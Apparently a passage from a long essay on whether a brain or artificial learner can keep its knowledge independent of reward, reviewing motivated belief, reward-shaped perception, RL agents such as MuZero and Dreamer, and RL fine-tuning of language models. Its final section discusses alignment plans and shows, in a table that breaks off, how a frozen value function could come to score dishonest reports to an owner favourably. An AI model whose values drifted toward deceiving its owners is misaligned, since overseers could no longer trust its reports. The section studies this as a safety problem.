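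Byrnes argues that desire steers thoughts the way it steers the eyes. An engineer who tries to work out why a new widget might fail has to keep the idea of failure in mind, which is unpleasant, so they tend to give up early. Working out how the widget might succeed is pleasant, so they carry on. They therefore end up knowing more about how it could work than about how it could break. Byrnes supports this with everyday examples instead of experiments, and he allows for exceptions, such as a worried parent who can't stop imagining why a child is late.

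If he is right, sampling can violate the separation hypothesis after all. Two engineers could look at the same drawings for the same length of time and learn different things, because their different hopes could lead them to different thoughts even with the same sensory input.

How much this matters depends on how soon a mistake has consequences. Byrnes points out that people rarely deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. People seldom suffer directly from a mistaken political belief, so they have less opportunity to learn better habits.

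### Can a wish change a belief directly?

In Byrnes's account, desire affects factual beliefs mostly by influencing which evidence people consider. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes a more direct effect. In his model, the brain first estimates how probable each hypothesis is from the evidence and its earlier expectations. It then unconsciously accepts the hypothesis with the highest expected value, counting everything the person stands to gain or lose by accepting it.

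Suppose someone's evidence implies a 0.2 probability that climate change is real. Accepting it is worth 10 to them if it is real and 2 if it is not, so the expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If accepting that climate change is a hoax has an expected value of 2, the model predicts that they will believe in climate change, even though their brain has calculated that it is probably not happening. An oil executive with different incentives could believe the opposite on the same evidence.

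This would be the most troubling form of value-laden belief, because the person could be wrong even with a fair sample. In the model, however, value leaves the original probability intact and enters only afterwards, at something like the readout. A neutral estimate would therefore still exist in the brain, even if the person could not consciously report it.

Rigoli presents the model as a theoretical proposal and says researchers still disagree about how much motivation contributes to belief. An experiment could compare the model with Byrnes's account by giving people with different incentives identical evidence and no choice about what to read. If their beliefs still followed their incentives, selective reading could not explain it, though selective thinking might.

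Some evidence suggests that people learn unevenly even from information they have already received. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* reports two experiments, with 20 people each, on learning from the outcomes of chosen and rejected options. Participants tended to discard information suggesting that they had chosen wrongly. However, they were learning how rewarding the options were, so the bias may be in the value function rather than the world model.

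### How should a brain divide a fixed budget?

Reward can also affect knowledge without favouring any particular belief. Suppose a brain has 100 units to divide between two stimuli. A unit could be a neuron that gives one noisy reading of the stimulus. If each reading is right on average and has a variance of 1, the average of *n* independent readings is also right on average and has a variance of 1/*n*. Let *w* be the stakes, meaning how much an error of a given size costs. The brain then has to minimise

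$$L = \frac{w_1}{n_1} + \frac{w_2}{n_2}, \qquad n_1 + n_2 = 100$$

At the best split, moving one unit from either stimulus to the other no longer helps. An extra unit reduces the cost by about *w*/*n*², so the split is best when

$$\frac{w_1}{n_1^2} = \frac{w_2}{n_2^2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{n_1}{n_2} = \sqrt{\frac{w_1}{w_2}}$$

The number of units should therefore be proportional to the square root of the stakes. If the stakes are 9 and 1, the square roots are 3 and 1, and the best split is 75 to 25. Its weighted error is 9/75 + 1/25 = 0.16. A neutral code, which ignores the stakes and splits the units 50 to 50, has a weighted error of 0.20. Dividing the units in direct proportion to the stakes, 90 to 10, also gives 0.20, so overweighting the stakes produces as much error here as ignoring them.

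Now suppose the stakes swap, so that errors about the second stimulus become the expensive ones:

| Code | Units | Error before the swap | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the old stakes | 75 and 25 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Neutral | 50 and 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tuned to the new stakes | 25 and 75 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Each of these codes is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average for both stimuli. The codes differ only in the spread of their answers. But the first and third are value-laden in the strict sense, because they would have been different if the stakes had been different, even with the same sensory input. A representation can therefore depend on value without containing any wishful beliefs.

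This holds for the raw readings, but if the brain combines them with an expectation, imprecision can bias its estimates. Suppose it expects a typical value and knows that stimuli vary around that value with a variance of 0.04. With 75 readings, the best estimate lies a quarter of the way from the reading to the typical value, and with 25 it lies halfway. An unusual low-stakes stimulus will therefore seem more ordinary than it is. This is a sensible way to use poor evidence, but it means reward can indirectly affect how a thing looks as well as how reliably the brain measures it.

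The derivation assumes that the budget is fixed. *Efficient coding under constraint drives neural systems towards criticality and sloppiness* (2026) makes a similar assumption, that the energy a neural system uses is proportional to its total precision. A brain that could add units when the stakes rose would not have to lose precision elsewhere. Bao's rats seemed to face a fixed budget, since the area for the paired tone grew as the areas for neighbouring tones shrank, although map area is only a rough guide to precision.

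### Do people see more precisely where errors cost more?

Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, tested this idea in people. On each trial, volunteers saw two striped patches and chose the one whose stripes were closer to a 45-degree diagonal. Under one rule, every correct choice was worth 15 Swiss francs. Under the other, the value of the chosen patch ranged from 1 franc for horizontal or vertical stripes to 46 francs for a perfect diagonal. The patches came from the same distribution under both rules, and people earned about the same on average.

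Keeping the distribution the same was essential, because precision can be uneven for reasons unrelated to value. If a brain meets one stimulus nine times as often as another, and errors about both are equally harmful, the best split is again 75 to 25. In natural scenes, horizontal and vertical edges are the most common, and people see them more precisely than diagonal ones.

With a fixed payment, all mistakes cost the same. With a variable payment, a mistake costs the difference in value between the two patches, so confusing near-identical patches costs almost nothing. Near the diagonals, where vision is least precise, people are most likely to confuse patches that differ a lot. The theory therefore predicts that with a variable payment, the brain will move some of its precision from common orientations to diagonal ones.

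In the first experiment, 25 people trained under both rules on different days. Under the variable rule, their choices improved more for diagonal stripes than for nearly horizontal or vertical ones, and this did not happen under the fixed rule. Before and after training, they also rotated a patch to match one they had just seen. After training with variable payments, their matches became more consistent for diagonals and less consistent near horizontal and vertical. Ordinary practice should have improved both, so a fixed amount of perceptual precision seems to have shifted toward the diagonals.

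In a second experiment, 61 people each trained under one rule, with patches in only two of four places on the screen. The shift in precision after variable payments appeared only in the trained places. Schaffner and colleagues conclude that the shift occurs early in vision, where neurons respond to particular positions, and not in a later circuit that compares values.

The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Several of the key differences were only just statistically significant, and nobody recorded from neurons in these tasks. People might also have learned to attend differently in the trained locations. Schaffner and colleagues accept that this could produce the shift without any lasting change in neural connections. The reward rule would then have changed how people used their vision without changing what their visual system had learned.

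Mice give similar results over a longer period. In *Rational inattention in mice*, Grujic, Brus and colleagues (2022) trained seven mice to turn a wheel towards the more vertical of two patterns. A correct choice earned milkshake. The amount was fixed under one rule, larger for more vertical patterns under a second, and larger for more horizontal patterns under a third. Each mouse spent 20 to 50 sessions with each rule, and the patterns came from the same distribution throughout.

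In a model fitted to the mice's choices, the animals were most precise about vertical patterns when those earned larger rewards, and precision shifted towards horizontal ones when the rewards were reversed. By the model's estimate, an animal using a badly allocated code would lose about 10 to 20% of its reward. That penalty is smaller than in the example with stakes of 9 and 1, where the weighted error more than doubles, but a hungry animal would still benefit from avoiding it.

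Surprisingly, these mice devoted more precision to patterns near vertical under all three rules, even though horizontal patterns were more common. Grujic and colleagues attribute this to noise in later stages of the decision, which can make extra precision about common stimuli less useful. The square-root rule omits this noise, so it shows why precision should depend on stakes but can't predict exactly how a real brain will allocate it.

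Precision should depend on how much reward a mistake would lose, which can be little even when the stimuli are highly valuable. Schaffner and colleagues calculated the best code for a case in which reward peaks in the middle of a range and falls away on both sides. Precision should dip near the peak, because two stimuli on either side of it are worth about the same and confusing them loses little reward.

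### Can later stages make up for a neutral code?

Schaffner and colleagues used artificial networks doing the same stripes task to test whether a brain could keep its sensory code neutral and let the circuits that make decisions handle value. They limited how much information the early layers could pass on and trained a network under the fixed-payment rule. Then they froze its early layers and retrained the rest under the variable rule. The network earned less than one trained under the variable rule from the start, however large they made its later layers. When they let the early layers change too, the gap disappeared.

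Later layers can't recover information the early layers have lost. If 25 readings are too few to tell two diagonals apart, further processing can't supply the missing 50.

This is a good argument that a learner with limited capacity benefits from letting reward shape its perception. It depends on that limit, because with enough capacity the early layers could pass on everything that either rule required. The frozen layers were also not strictly neutral, since they had learned from a rewarded task too, though one that penalized all mistakes equally.

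Schaffner and colleagues also give an example from the blowfly, in which evolution may have adapted sensory coding to reward. Neurons in the fly's retina respond to contrast in a way that closely fits a code for maximising reward, and fits a code for minimising mistakes less closely. The calculation assumes that higher contrast means better food, which nobody has established, and they call the example anecdotal. If it is right, the fly's vision reflects what was good for its ancestors, but it would not be value-laden in the sense that matters for the separation hypothesis, because a fly raised with different rewards might have the same retina.

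### When does a useful concept become a false belief?

A learner that drops a feature has no false belief about it. The mushroom picker who ignores height can't say how tall the edible mushrooms were, and someone who studied the same mushrooms to find the tallest might not remember their gill colour, but everything they both believe about the mushrooms could be true.

The picker can go wrong when they generalise. Suppose they group two edible species together because the difference between them has never mattered, but one always grows under birches and the other never does. If the picker has found equal numbers of each, they will expect any edible mushroom to have a 50% chance of growing under a birch, which is true of the group but of neither species. Reward led them to use a category that was too coarse for the new question, rather than making them believe something pleasant.

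When value is part of a concept, as with "pest", two people can agree on everything about rats' behaviour and still disagree about whether rats are pests, without either being mistaken.

Valence can sometimes help answer factual questions. Byrnes points out that a company that makes great mufflers probably makes good tyres too. A good feeling about the company summarises earlier evidence about it, and good qualities often go together. He also argues that if you know only that he likes "fleeps" and dislikes "floops", you have a little evidence that a fleep is not a kind of floop.

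Valence misleads people when it comes from something irrelevant to the question. If you dislike Ahmed because he is rude, you may underrate his ballet technique, since "talented" is a word for things people feel good about. Byrnes thinks people can learn to notice and correct for this, and can even overcorrect.

### The case for neutral knowledge

Someone who defends neutral knowledge could accept most of this and reply that it concerns how much people know, not whether what they know is true. Reward depends on facts. A poisonous mushroom has a different chemistry from an edible one whatever anyone wants, so a brain that keeps distinctions that predict reward will mostly keep real ones. The mice in Zhong's experiment learned to tell textures apart without any reward, so the brain also keeps some distinctions that do not predict reward.

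There are practical reasons for a brain to represent the world as it is. Schaffner and colleagues discuss the example of salt, where too little and too much are both bad. An animal that perceived only how good its food was would have the same experience in both cases, so it would not know whether it needed more salt or less. To know that, an animal has to represent the amount of salt separately from how good that amount is.

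Goals also change. In the example with 100 units, if the brain can't retune, the code tuned to the old stakes does better than the neutral code only when those stakes apply more than about 81% of the time. An animal whose needs change from day to day may therefore do best with a nearly neutral code, at least in the parts of its brain that are slow to retune.

Learners with different rewards may also come to agree. Suppose one learner divides its 100 units 75 to 25 between two stimuli, and another divides its 100 units 25 to 75. Their estimates of either stimulus typically differ by √(1/75 + 1/25), or about 0.23. If both had 100 times as many units, the typical difference would be 0.023. As long as each keeps gathering evidence about both stimuli, their knowledge converges on the same facts and the influence of reward becomes negligible.

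This is a strong defence of neutrality where uneven precision is the only problem. It doesn't cover the employee who has stopped drinking the office coffee and so gets no more evidence about it. More evidence about rats won't settle whether they are pests either. Real brains also have limited capacity and time, so even where two learners would eventually agree, reward can determine what each of them knows for most of their lives.

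### Is "cruel" a fact or a value?

Philosophers have a separate reason to doubt that knowledge can be free of values. Calling someone cruel condemns them, but it also describes what they do, since not every bad act is cruel. Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concepts" for such ideas in 1985, in contrast to thin ones such as "good" and "wrong", which evaluate without describing much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that he thought applying a thick concept depends on how the world is and also often gives someone a reason to act. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* quotes his remark that such concepts seem to express "a union of fact and value".

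The simplest way to break up this union is to say that a thick concept is a neutral description with approval or disapproval added. John McDowell, another philosopher, argued in 1981 that this can't be right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* illustrates his argument with the word "chaste" and an outsider who has no understanding of the sexual morality behind it:

1. If "chaste" were a neutral description plus approval, the outsider could learn the description alone and correctly predict what insiders would call chaste in new cases.
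2. The outsider could not do this without some grasp of why insiders approve.
3. So "chaste" is not a neutral description plus approval.

R. M. Hare, who had drawn a similar distinction between two kinds of evaluative word in the 1950s, rejected the second premise. He thought the outsider could notice what the acts called chaste had in common and apply the word to similar acts. McDowell's supporters reply that only someone who grasps the evaluation can recognise what these acts have in common.

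Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept the second premise and reject the first. They argue that a description can limit what a word applies to without settling every case. On their analysis, "selfish" in one sense means roughly that an act is wrong because it puts the agent's happiness before other people's in some particular way, which the word leaves open. A strict impartialist will say it is selfish to choose 10 units of happiness for yourself over 11 for others. Someone who thinks people may favour themselves a little will disagree, but will still call it selfish to choose 10 over 1,000.

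An outsider has to know what these two people think is wrong to predict how they will use the word. Yet the analysis contains only a description and the thin concept "wrong", and it keeps the two separate. This seems to answer McDowell's argument, at least for words that fit the pattern. Elstein and Hurka say they are replying to one argument, not proving that every thick concept can be divided this way.

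This dispute is about what words mean, whereas the separation hypothesis is about what causes a brain to represent things as it does, so settling one would not settle the other. "Vertical" is a neutral word, but the rewards in Grujic's experiment seem to have changed how precisely mice saw vertical stripes. Other people's values are facts about the world, so a learner that only predicted its input might learn to use "cruel" correctly by learning when people say it and what they disapprove of.

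McDowell's argument does not rule out such a learner. He allows that an outsider can understand a community's admiration without sharing it, and Williams thought that an anthropologist had to grasp the point of a concept at least in imagination. It is less clear whether someone who had never approved or disapproved of anything could grasp that point even in imagination.

Williams distinguished science from ethics by whether people could be expected to agree. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought scientists might converge on one account of the world because it was correct from any perspective, but he didn't expect ethical beliefs to converge in this way. McDowell and Hilary Putnam objected that science depends on a perspective too. Uneven precision supports a modest version of their objection, since two scientists with different interests may measure different things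 more exactly without disagreeing about any of them.

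## Can an artificial learner keep its world model independent of its rewards?

Unlike a neuroscientist studying a brain, the designer of an artificial network can decide where reward signals go. The network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs a task. The training program works backwards from the loss through the layers, calculating how to change each weight, and the designer can stop this calculation at any layer. If the calculation for every loss that involves reward stops before the layers that represent the world, reward cannot change those layers directly.

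Some designers use reward to train the whole network, while others don't use it to train the representation at all. Comparing their agents shows how each choice affects an agent's knowledge and how much it reduces performance.

### Models that learn only what affects value

In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games and to play chess, shogi and Go better than any human. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that MuZero converts a picture of the board or screen into a hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates for each move it considers. The hidden state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the picture. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that MuZero's losses include only the reward, the value and the policy (the choice of move). The model can therefore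 predict value correctly without correctly predicting what the program will see next.

Suppose there are three rooms, worth 0, 5 and 10, and an action always leads to the room worth 5. A true model predicts that room, while a second model predicts a 50% chance of the room worth 0 and a 50% chance of the room worth 10. The second model's expected value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as the true model's. An agent that plans by expected value would therefore make the same choice with either, even though the two models predict completely different rooms.

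Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a definition. For a policy *π* and a function *v* that assigns a value to each state, a model gives the update

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

where the policy chooses the action *a*, and the model supplies the reward *r* and the next state *s′*. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they give the same update in every state for every policy and function in the set.

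Adding value functions rules out more of the wrong models. If a different reward makes the three rooms worth 0, 2 and 10, the true model gives 2 while the fifty-fifty model still gives 5, so only the true model is right for both sets of values. Grimm and colleagues prove that with enough policies and functions, only a perfect model of the environment remains. An agent with many different goals therefore has to learn more about its environment than an agent with one.

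An agent that learns in this way can violate the separation hypothesis, because two copies with the same input but different rewards may learn different models. They won't necessarily, because the losses permit wrong models without favouring them.

Grimm and colleagues defend this approach because models have limited capacity, much like the argument for dividing 100 units according to the stakes. They show that a model too small to capture the whole environment can get the values wrong if it learns to predict as accurately as possible, even when another model of the same size would get them exactly right.

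*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that MuZero's model evaluates unfamiliar policies poorly, which limits how much planning can improve the program's play. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its search favours moves that its policy already favours, for which the model is more accurate.

Even with the same reward, a network's representation depends on what the reward trains it to do. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks with the same architecture to find the goal in a maze with six left-or-right choices. One learned the value of each action, and the other mainly learned which action to take. Both solved the maze, but places in equivalent positions relative to the goal produced similar activity in the first network, while places with the same best action produced similar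 activity in the second.

The two methods collect their data differently, so the researchers trained a third network that learned values but collected data the way the second method did. Its representation resembled the first network's, which suggests the difference came from the learning objective. In selected Atari games, methods that captured the structure of the environment also transferred better to new tasks.

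### Training the representation without reward

In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained the encoder, the layers that turn an image into a representation, without using reward. The encoder learned by matching each image to the one that came shortly afterwards in the same sequence, out of hundreds of candidates. Reward trained only the layers that chose actions.

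In all six robot-control tasks and in the 3D environments, this agent did about as well as one trained on reward throughout, or better. The benefits were clearest when rewards were rare. In a game of laser tag, agents at first often saw opponents but rarely tagged one. The agent that learned only from reward ended with an average score of zero, while the other learned useful features from the matching exercise before it had earned much reward. Similarly, Zhong's mice learned to distinguish textures without any water rewards.

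In five of eight Atari games, the agent with the reward-free encoder did as well as the agent trained on reward in the ordinary way. It did worse in the other three, particularly Breakout and Space Invaders. Combining the matching exercise with ordinary reward training improved the scores in these games. A general weakness of a reward-free loss is that it gives no extra weight to a small object that decides the game.

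But in Breakout, the encoder's training data may have mattered more than the missing reward. In another experiment, Stooke and colleagues trained encoders without reward on recordings of partly trained agents, then froze the encoders. An agent using one of these frozen encoders matched the fully reward-trained agent in Breakout. However, the agents in the recordings had learned to play by pursuing reward.

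Reward also influenced the encoder through the choice of training images. In one maze, where the agent seldom saw the goal, an encoder trained on images drawn evenly from past experience did slightly worse than one trained by reward. The researchers then drew each image with a probability proportional to 1 plus the size of the rewards that followed, counting later rewards for less. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, so an image from just before it was about 11 times as likely to be drawn as one with no reward to come. With this change, the agent did better than the one trained by reward.

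The encoder's loss still did not include reward, but reward determined how often the encoder trained on each image. This resembles the gating route in the brain. The formula also treats positive and negative rewards alike, so reward acts as a signal of importance, like the one that seems to lift the brake on plasticity in Bayazitov's mice.

A representation trained by reward alone can omit basic facts about the task. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) measured how much information agents' representations contained about the true state of their surroundings. In a task where a robot hand rotates Baoding balls in its palm, an agent that also learned to predict what would happen next captured nearly three times as much of this information as a reward-only agent. In a ball-bouncing task, only the predictive agent's representation included both the ball's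 position and its vertical speed.

The choice of reward-free objective also affects what an agent represents. In one of the robot tasks, agents that learned to reconstruct their input captured none of the measured information.

### Which losses train Dreamer?

The Dreamer family of agents falls between these designs. A Dreamer agent learns a world model and then practises inside it, trying out actions in imagined futures. In DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the world model summarises the current situation in a latent state. Several predictions train this latent state at once:

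| What the network learns to predict | Does the target depend on reward? |
|---|---|
| The current image or other input | No |
| The next latent state, given the action | Not directly |
| Whether the episode continues | No, though the task determines when it ends |
| The current reward | Yes |
| The total reward to come | Yes |

Reward can therefore influence the latent state, because the last two targets depend on the rewards. To find out which targets mattered most, Hafner and colleagues ran two altered versions of the agent on 14 tasks. In one, the reward and value predictions did not train the latent state, and in the other, reconstruction of the input did not. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction, but the experiment measured only scores, so it does not show how much the latent states differed.

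*MuDreamer* (2024), which presents a version of Dreamer without reconstruction, describes the original world model as self-supervised even though it predicts reward. The description makes sense if reward is one more event to predict, like the juice that follows a tone. But a world model that is "self-supervised" in this sense may still be influenced by reward.

A later agent separates the stages more clearly. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe Dreamer 4, which learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of other people's recorded play without playing the game itself. It trained in three phases:

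1. One network learned to compress video frames, and a second learned to predict the compressed video from the players' actions. Neither used reward.
2. The researchers froze the first network. They added units to the second that predicted rewards and actions, and trained it on these predictions along with the video.
3. The agent practised in imagined games. Reward trained only the parts that chose actions and estimated value, while the rest of the world model stayed frozen.

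In the second phase, the added units received input from the rest of the network but sent none back. An agent's current task could therefore affect the predicted video only through the actions the agent chose. However, learning to predict rewards could change the weights that the added units relied on, so reward could affect the second network, though it had not affected the first.

Half of the recordings in the second phase showed players completing a task. The researchers trained the model to predict video only on the other half, which they had not selected for success, "to avoid optimistic generations". If almost every recording of someone looking for iron ends with iron, a model that learns to predict those recordings accurately will predict finding iron too often in ordinary play. Biased sampling would cause this optimism even if reward had no direct effect on the predictions.

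In 1,000 hour-long games, the agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron one 29% of the time and found diamonds in 0.7%. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds after learning only from recordings. Letting the whole network learn in the third phase brought small benefits but took more computation, so freezing the world model at that point sacrificed little performance. But the world model had already trained on rewards by then. Someone who wanted fixed values would need to freeze the other parts instead.

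### Successor features

A designer can also separate facts from values in the way the agent calculates value. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced a method for this, building on Peter Dayan's work from 1993. It assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features:

$$r = \phi \cdot w$$

Here *φ* lists what the agent gets at that step, such as units of water and food, and *w* lists what each is worth. Because *w* is the same at every step, it can come outside the sum that gives the value of an action, *Q*:

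$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t \cdot w\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t\right] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

The successor features, *ψ*, are the amounts of each feature that the agent expects to collect if it takes a given action and then follows policy *π*.

Suppose an agent expects 3 units of water and no food if it turns left, so *ψ* = (3, 0). If it turns right, it expects 1 unit of water and 2 of food, so *ψ* = (1, 2). If only water is valuable, *w* = (1, 0), so turning left is worth 3 and turning right is worth 1. If only food is valuable, *w* = (0, 1), so turning left is worth 0 and turning right is worth 2. The agent's choice reverses without any relearning, because *ψ* is the same in both cases. For other weights, the agent turns left whenever a unit of water is worth more than a unit of food.

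*Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) describes this as separating reward from the environment's dynamics, with *w* representing the agent's preferences. This is the cleanest formal split between knowledge and values, but some trace of earlier rewards remains.

For example, the left turn might lead to a room with 3 units of water at one end and 4 units of food at the other, with time for the agent to reach only one. While the agent was learning, only water was rewarded, so it always went to the water and learned *ψ* = (3, 0) for turning left. Now only food is rewarded. The agent calculates that left is worth 0 and turns right for 2 units of food, although it could have turned left and collected 4.

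The agent's *ψ* correctly predicts what its old policy would collect, but its old rewards produced that policy. *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (2019) calls successor features "reward-independent". They don't depend on the current *w*, but they can still depend on past rewards through the policy.

An agent can partly solve this by storing several policies, each with its own *ψ*, and taking the action in each state that looks best under any of them. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) reports that this can produce good behaviour on new tasks almost instantly. In the room with food and water, though, this method would help only if one of the stored policies went to the food.

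An agent also can't value a feature it has never learned. Suppose one path has clean water and another has contaminated water, but *φ* counts only amounts of water and food. Both paths then have *ψ* = (3, 0), and no choice of *w* can make the agent prefer the clean water. The 2018 work shows that some performance guarantees are possible even when the listed features cannot fully express the new reward, but these guarantees don't enable the agent to distinguish between options with identical features.

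According to *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022), the features often represent things the agent cares about. If somebody chose them for that reason, values influenced the agent's knowledge before anyone set *w*. A network that learned its features by predicting one reward could have the same problem, because predicting that reward might never have required it to represent contamination.

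### How far does reward change a language model?

Researchers can use language models to measure how reward changes an existing representation. These models first learn to predict text, without reward. Many then go through reinforcement learning, in which a correct answer to a maths problem might earn a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. Researchers often compare the result with that of supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked answers.

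Reinforcement learning leaves most of a language model's weights nearly unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large model that trained this way for more than 8,000 steps, 86% were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. In *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning altered about 5% of the weights, while an earlier phase of training on selected text altered more than 90%.

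"Unchanged" overstates the case somewhat. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) explains that computers store these weights with limited precision, which hides very small updates. Mukherjee and colleagues found the visible changes spread fairly evenly across nearly all layers.

Measurements of the networks' activity also show little change. A common method checks whether inputs that produced similar activity before training still do afterwards, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. Runwal and colleagues found scores above 0.998 after reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (2025) used a related measure on models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

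The same contrast appears in structures related to model behaviour. According to *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), reinforcement learning on checkable answers largely preserved the activity patterns that represented concepts relevant to safe behaviour, while supervised fine-tuning shifted several of them. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) also found that supervised fine-tuning moved behaviour-related structures further from the original model than reinforcement learning did.

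A change can be important even when the similarity score is high. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised one model's score on a set of maths problems from 26% to 77%. The researchers trained a separate network to break the model's activity into features, many of which people can interpret. Most of these features were present both before and after reinforcement learning.

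They also identified 50 features in one model and 16 in another that seemed to help the models apply their training to unrelated questions. With these features strengthened, the original models correctly answered 12.5% to 55.6% of the questions that only the trained versions had got right before. Some of these corrections may be luck, because a model that replaces a wrong answer with another at random will be right a third of the time on a question with four options.

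In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed features through 13 stages of training in a small model. Only about ten changed substantially. Those that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps. Some that weakened responded to the objects and units in the problem.

When the researchers added the strengthened features to the original model's activity, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less, so most of the early improvement came from putting answers in a format the automatic grader could recognise. Another 2,000 steps of training improved the model's reasoning somewhat, raising the share of correct answers in any format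 from 30% to 41%.

The largest changes in Du and colleagues' features were in late layers, near the output. Reward may have mainly trained the readout, but the pattern could also arise if the weights changed equally in every layer, because a small change in an early layer affects every layer after it and differences in activity can build up with depth. Mukherjee found that the altered weights were spread across the layers, which makes this second explanation plausible.

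Reward can also alter a network's activity without changing any weights. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studied networks that learn a maze from a record of earlier moves. The networks' representation of the rewarded place was sometimes further from those of other places when the record included rewards than when the researchers set every reward to zero.

### Why does reward change so little?

Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model produces one, which explains part of the result. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a correct solution on each attempt has only about a 1% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts, so training favours skills the model already has. Du's group took 29 problems that another small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, that model solved all 29 even without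 the reinforcement learning.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows that rewards can take a model beyond what it could already do. In a controlled sequence-generation task, rewards for final success alone could not do this, but rewards that gave accurate feedback more often taught the model behaviours that the original almost never produced. Reward may therefore change representations more when it carries more information.

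The source of the training text also seems to matter. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that the weights change little mainly because the model learns from text close to what it would already write. They found similarly sparse changes after one kind of supervised training, in which the model learns from a selection of its own answers. If they are right, reward itself may not be the reason reinforcement learning changes the weights so little, and a model that learned from rewards on very unfamiliar text might change much more.

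These studies all suggest that a few thousand steps of reward training don't necessarily rebuild an existing representation. They don't test the separation hypothesis directly, because they mostly compare a model with an earlier version of itself. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same text with different rewards, then compare their features. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes this difficult, because the two copies would soon write different text and learn from it.

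### Keeping reward out of the loss does not keep it out of the data

The same difficulty arises for any agent that acts, even if reward never trains its encoder. Suppose two Minecraft agents have identical encoders trained without reward. One earns reward for diamonds and spends 90 of its first 100 hours in caves and 10 in fields. The other earns reward for wheat and does the reverse.

An encoder's loss averages its errors over the images it has seen, so errors about caves count nine times as much for the miner as errors about fields. If its encoder has a fixed budget, the best split between caves and fields is 75 to 25, the same as for stakes of 9 and 1. Reward has made the encoder's precision uneven just by influencing where the miner went.

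Places that an agent never visits are a bigger problem. When Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model only on videos of Minecraft's ordinary landscape, it was poor at generating scenes from the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks. An agent that gets no reward for visiting the Nether might never go there, so its world model could have the same gap.

This effect also comes through the sampling route, so it does not count against the separation hypothesis, but it is still a practical problem for anyone who wants a neutral world model. Training on a fixed set of recordings stops the agent's rewards from selecting its data, but the recordings reflect the priorities of the people who made them. Another option is to collect data by acting at random. Stooke and colleagues found that first training an encoder on 100,000 steps of random play helped in several Atari games, but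 random actions are unlikely to reach the parts of a difficult game that require skill.

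## Could values be fixed while knowledge keeps changing?

Dreamer 4's designers froze its world model, but a machine with stable values would need a frozen value function and a world model that keeps learning. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes describes two general plans for a brain-like AGI. Designers could choose a reward function that leads to good desires or intervene on the desires themselves. His *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* takes the second approach. The machine first learns about the world until it has a concept of, say, human flourishing. Its designers then find the activity that represents this concept and edit the value function to give the concept a very high value.

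If they also froze the value function at that point, the machine might still stop valuing flourishing. The activity that represents flourishing may change as the machine learns, and the frozen value function would then respond to something else. This could happen even if the machine's knowledge were perfectly neutral. A separate problem arises if its knowledge is value-laden. Rewards from before the freeze may have determined which distinctions the world model contains, and freezing the value function does not restore the missing ones.

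### The same weights can come to mean something else

Suppose a machine represents each report it could give its owner as two numbers. Its value function multiplies them by the weights *w* = (1, −1) and adds the results. An honest report has the code (1, 0), so it scores 1, and a dishonest one has the code (0, 1), so it scores −1. The designers freeze *w*. The world model keeps learning, and in the process its code rotates:

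| Rotation | Honest report | Score | Dishonest report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | −1 |
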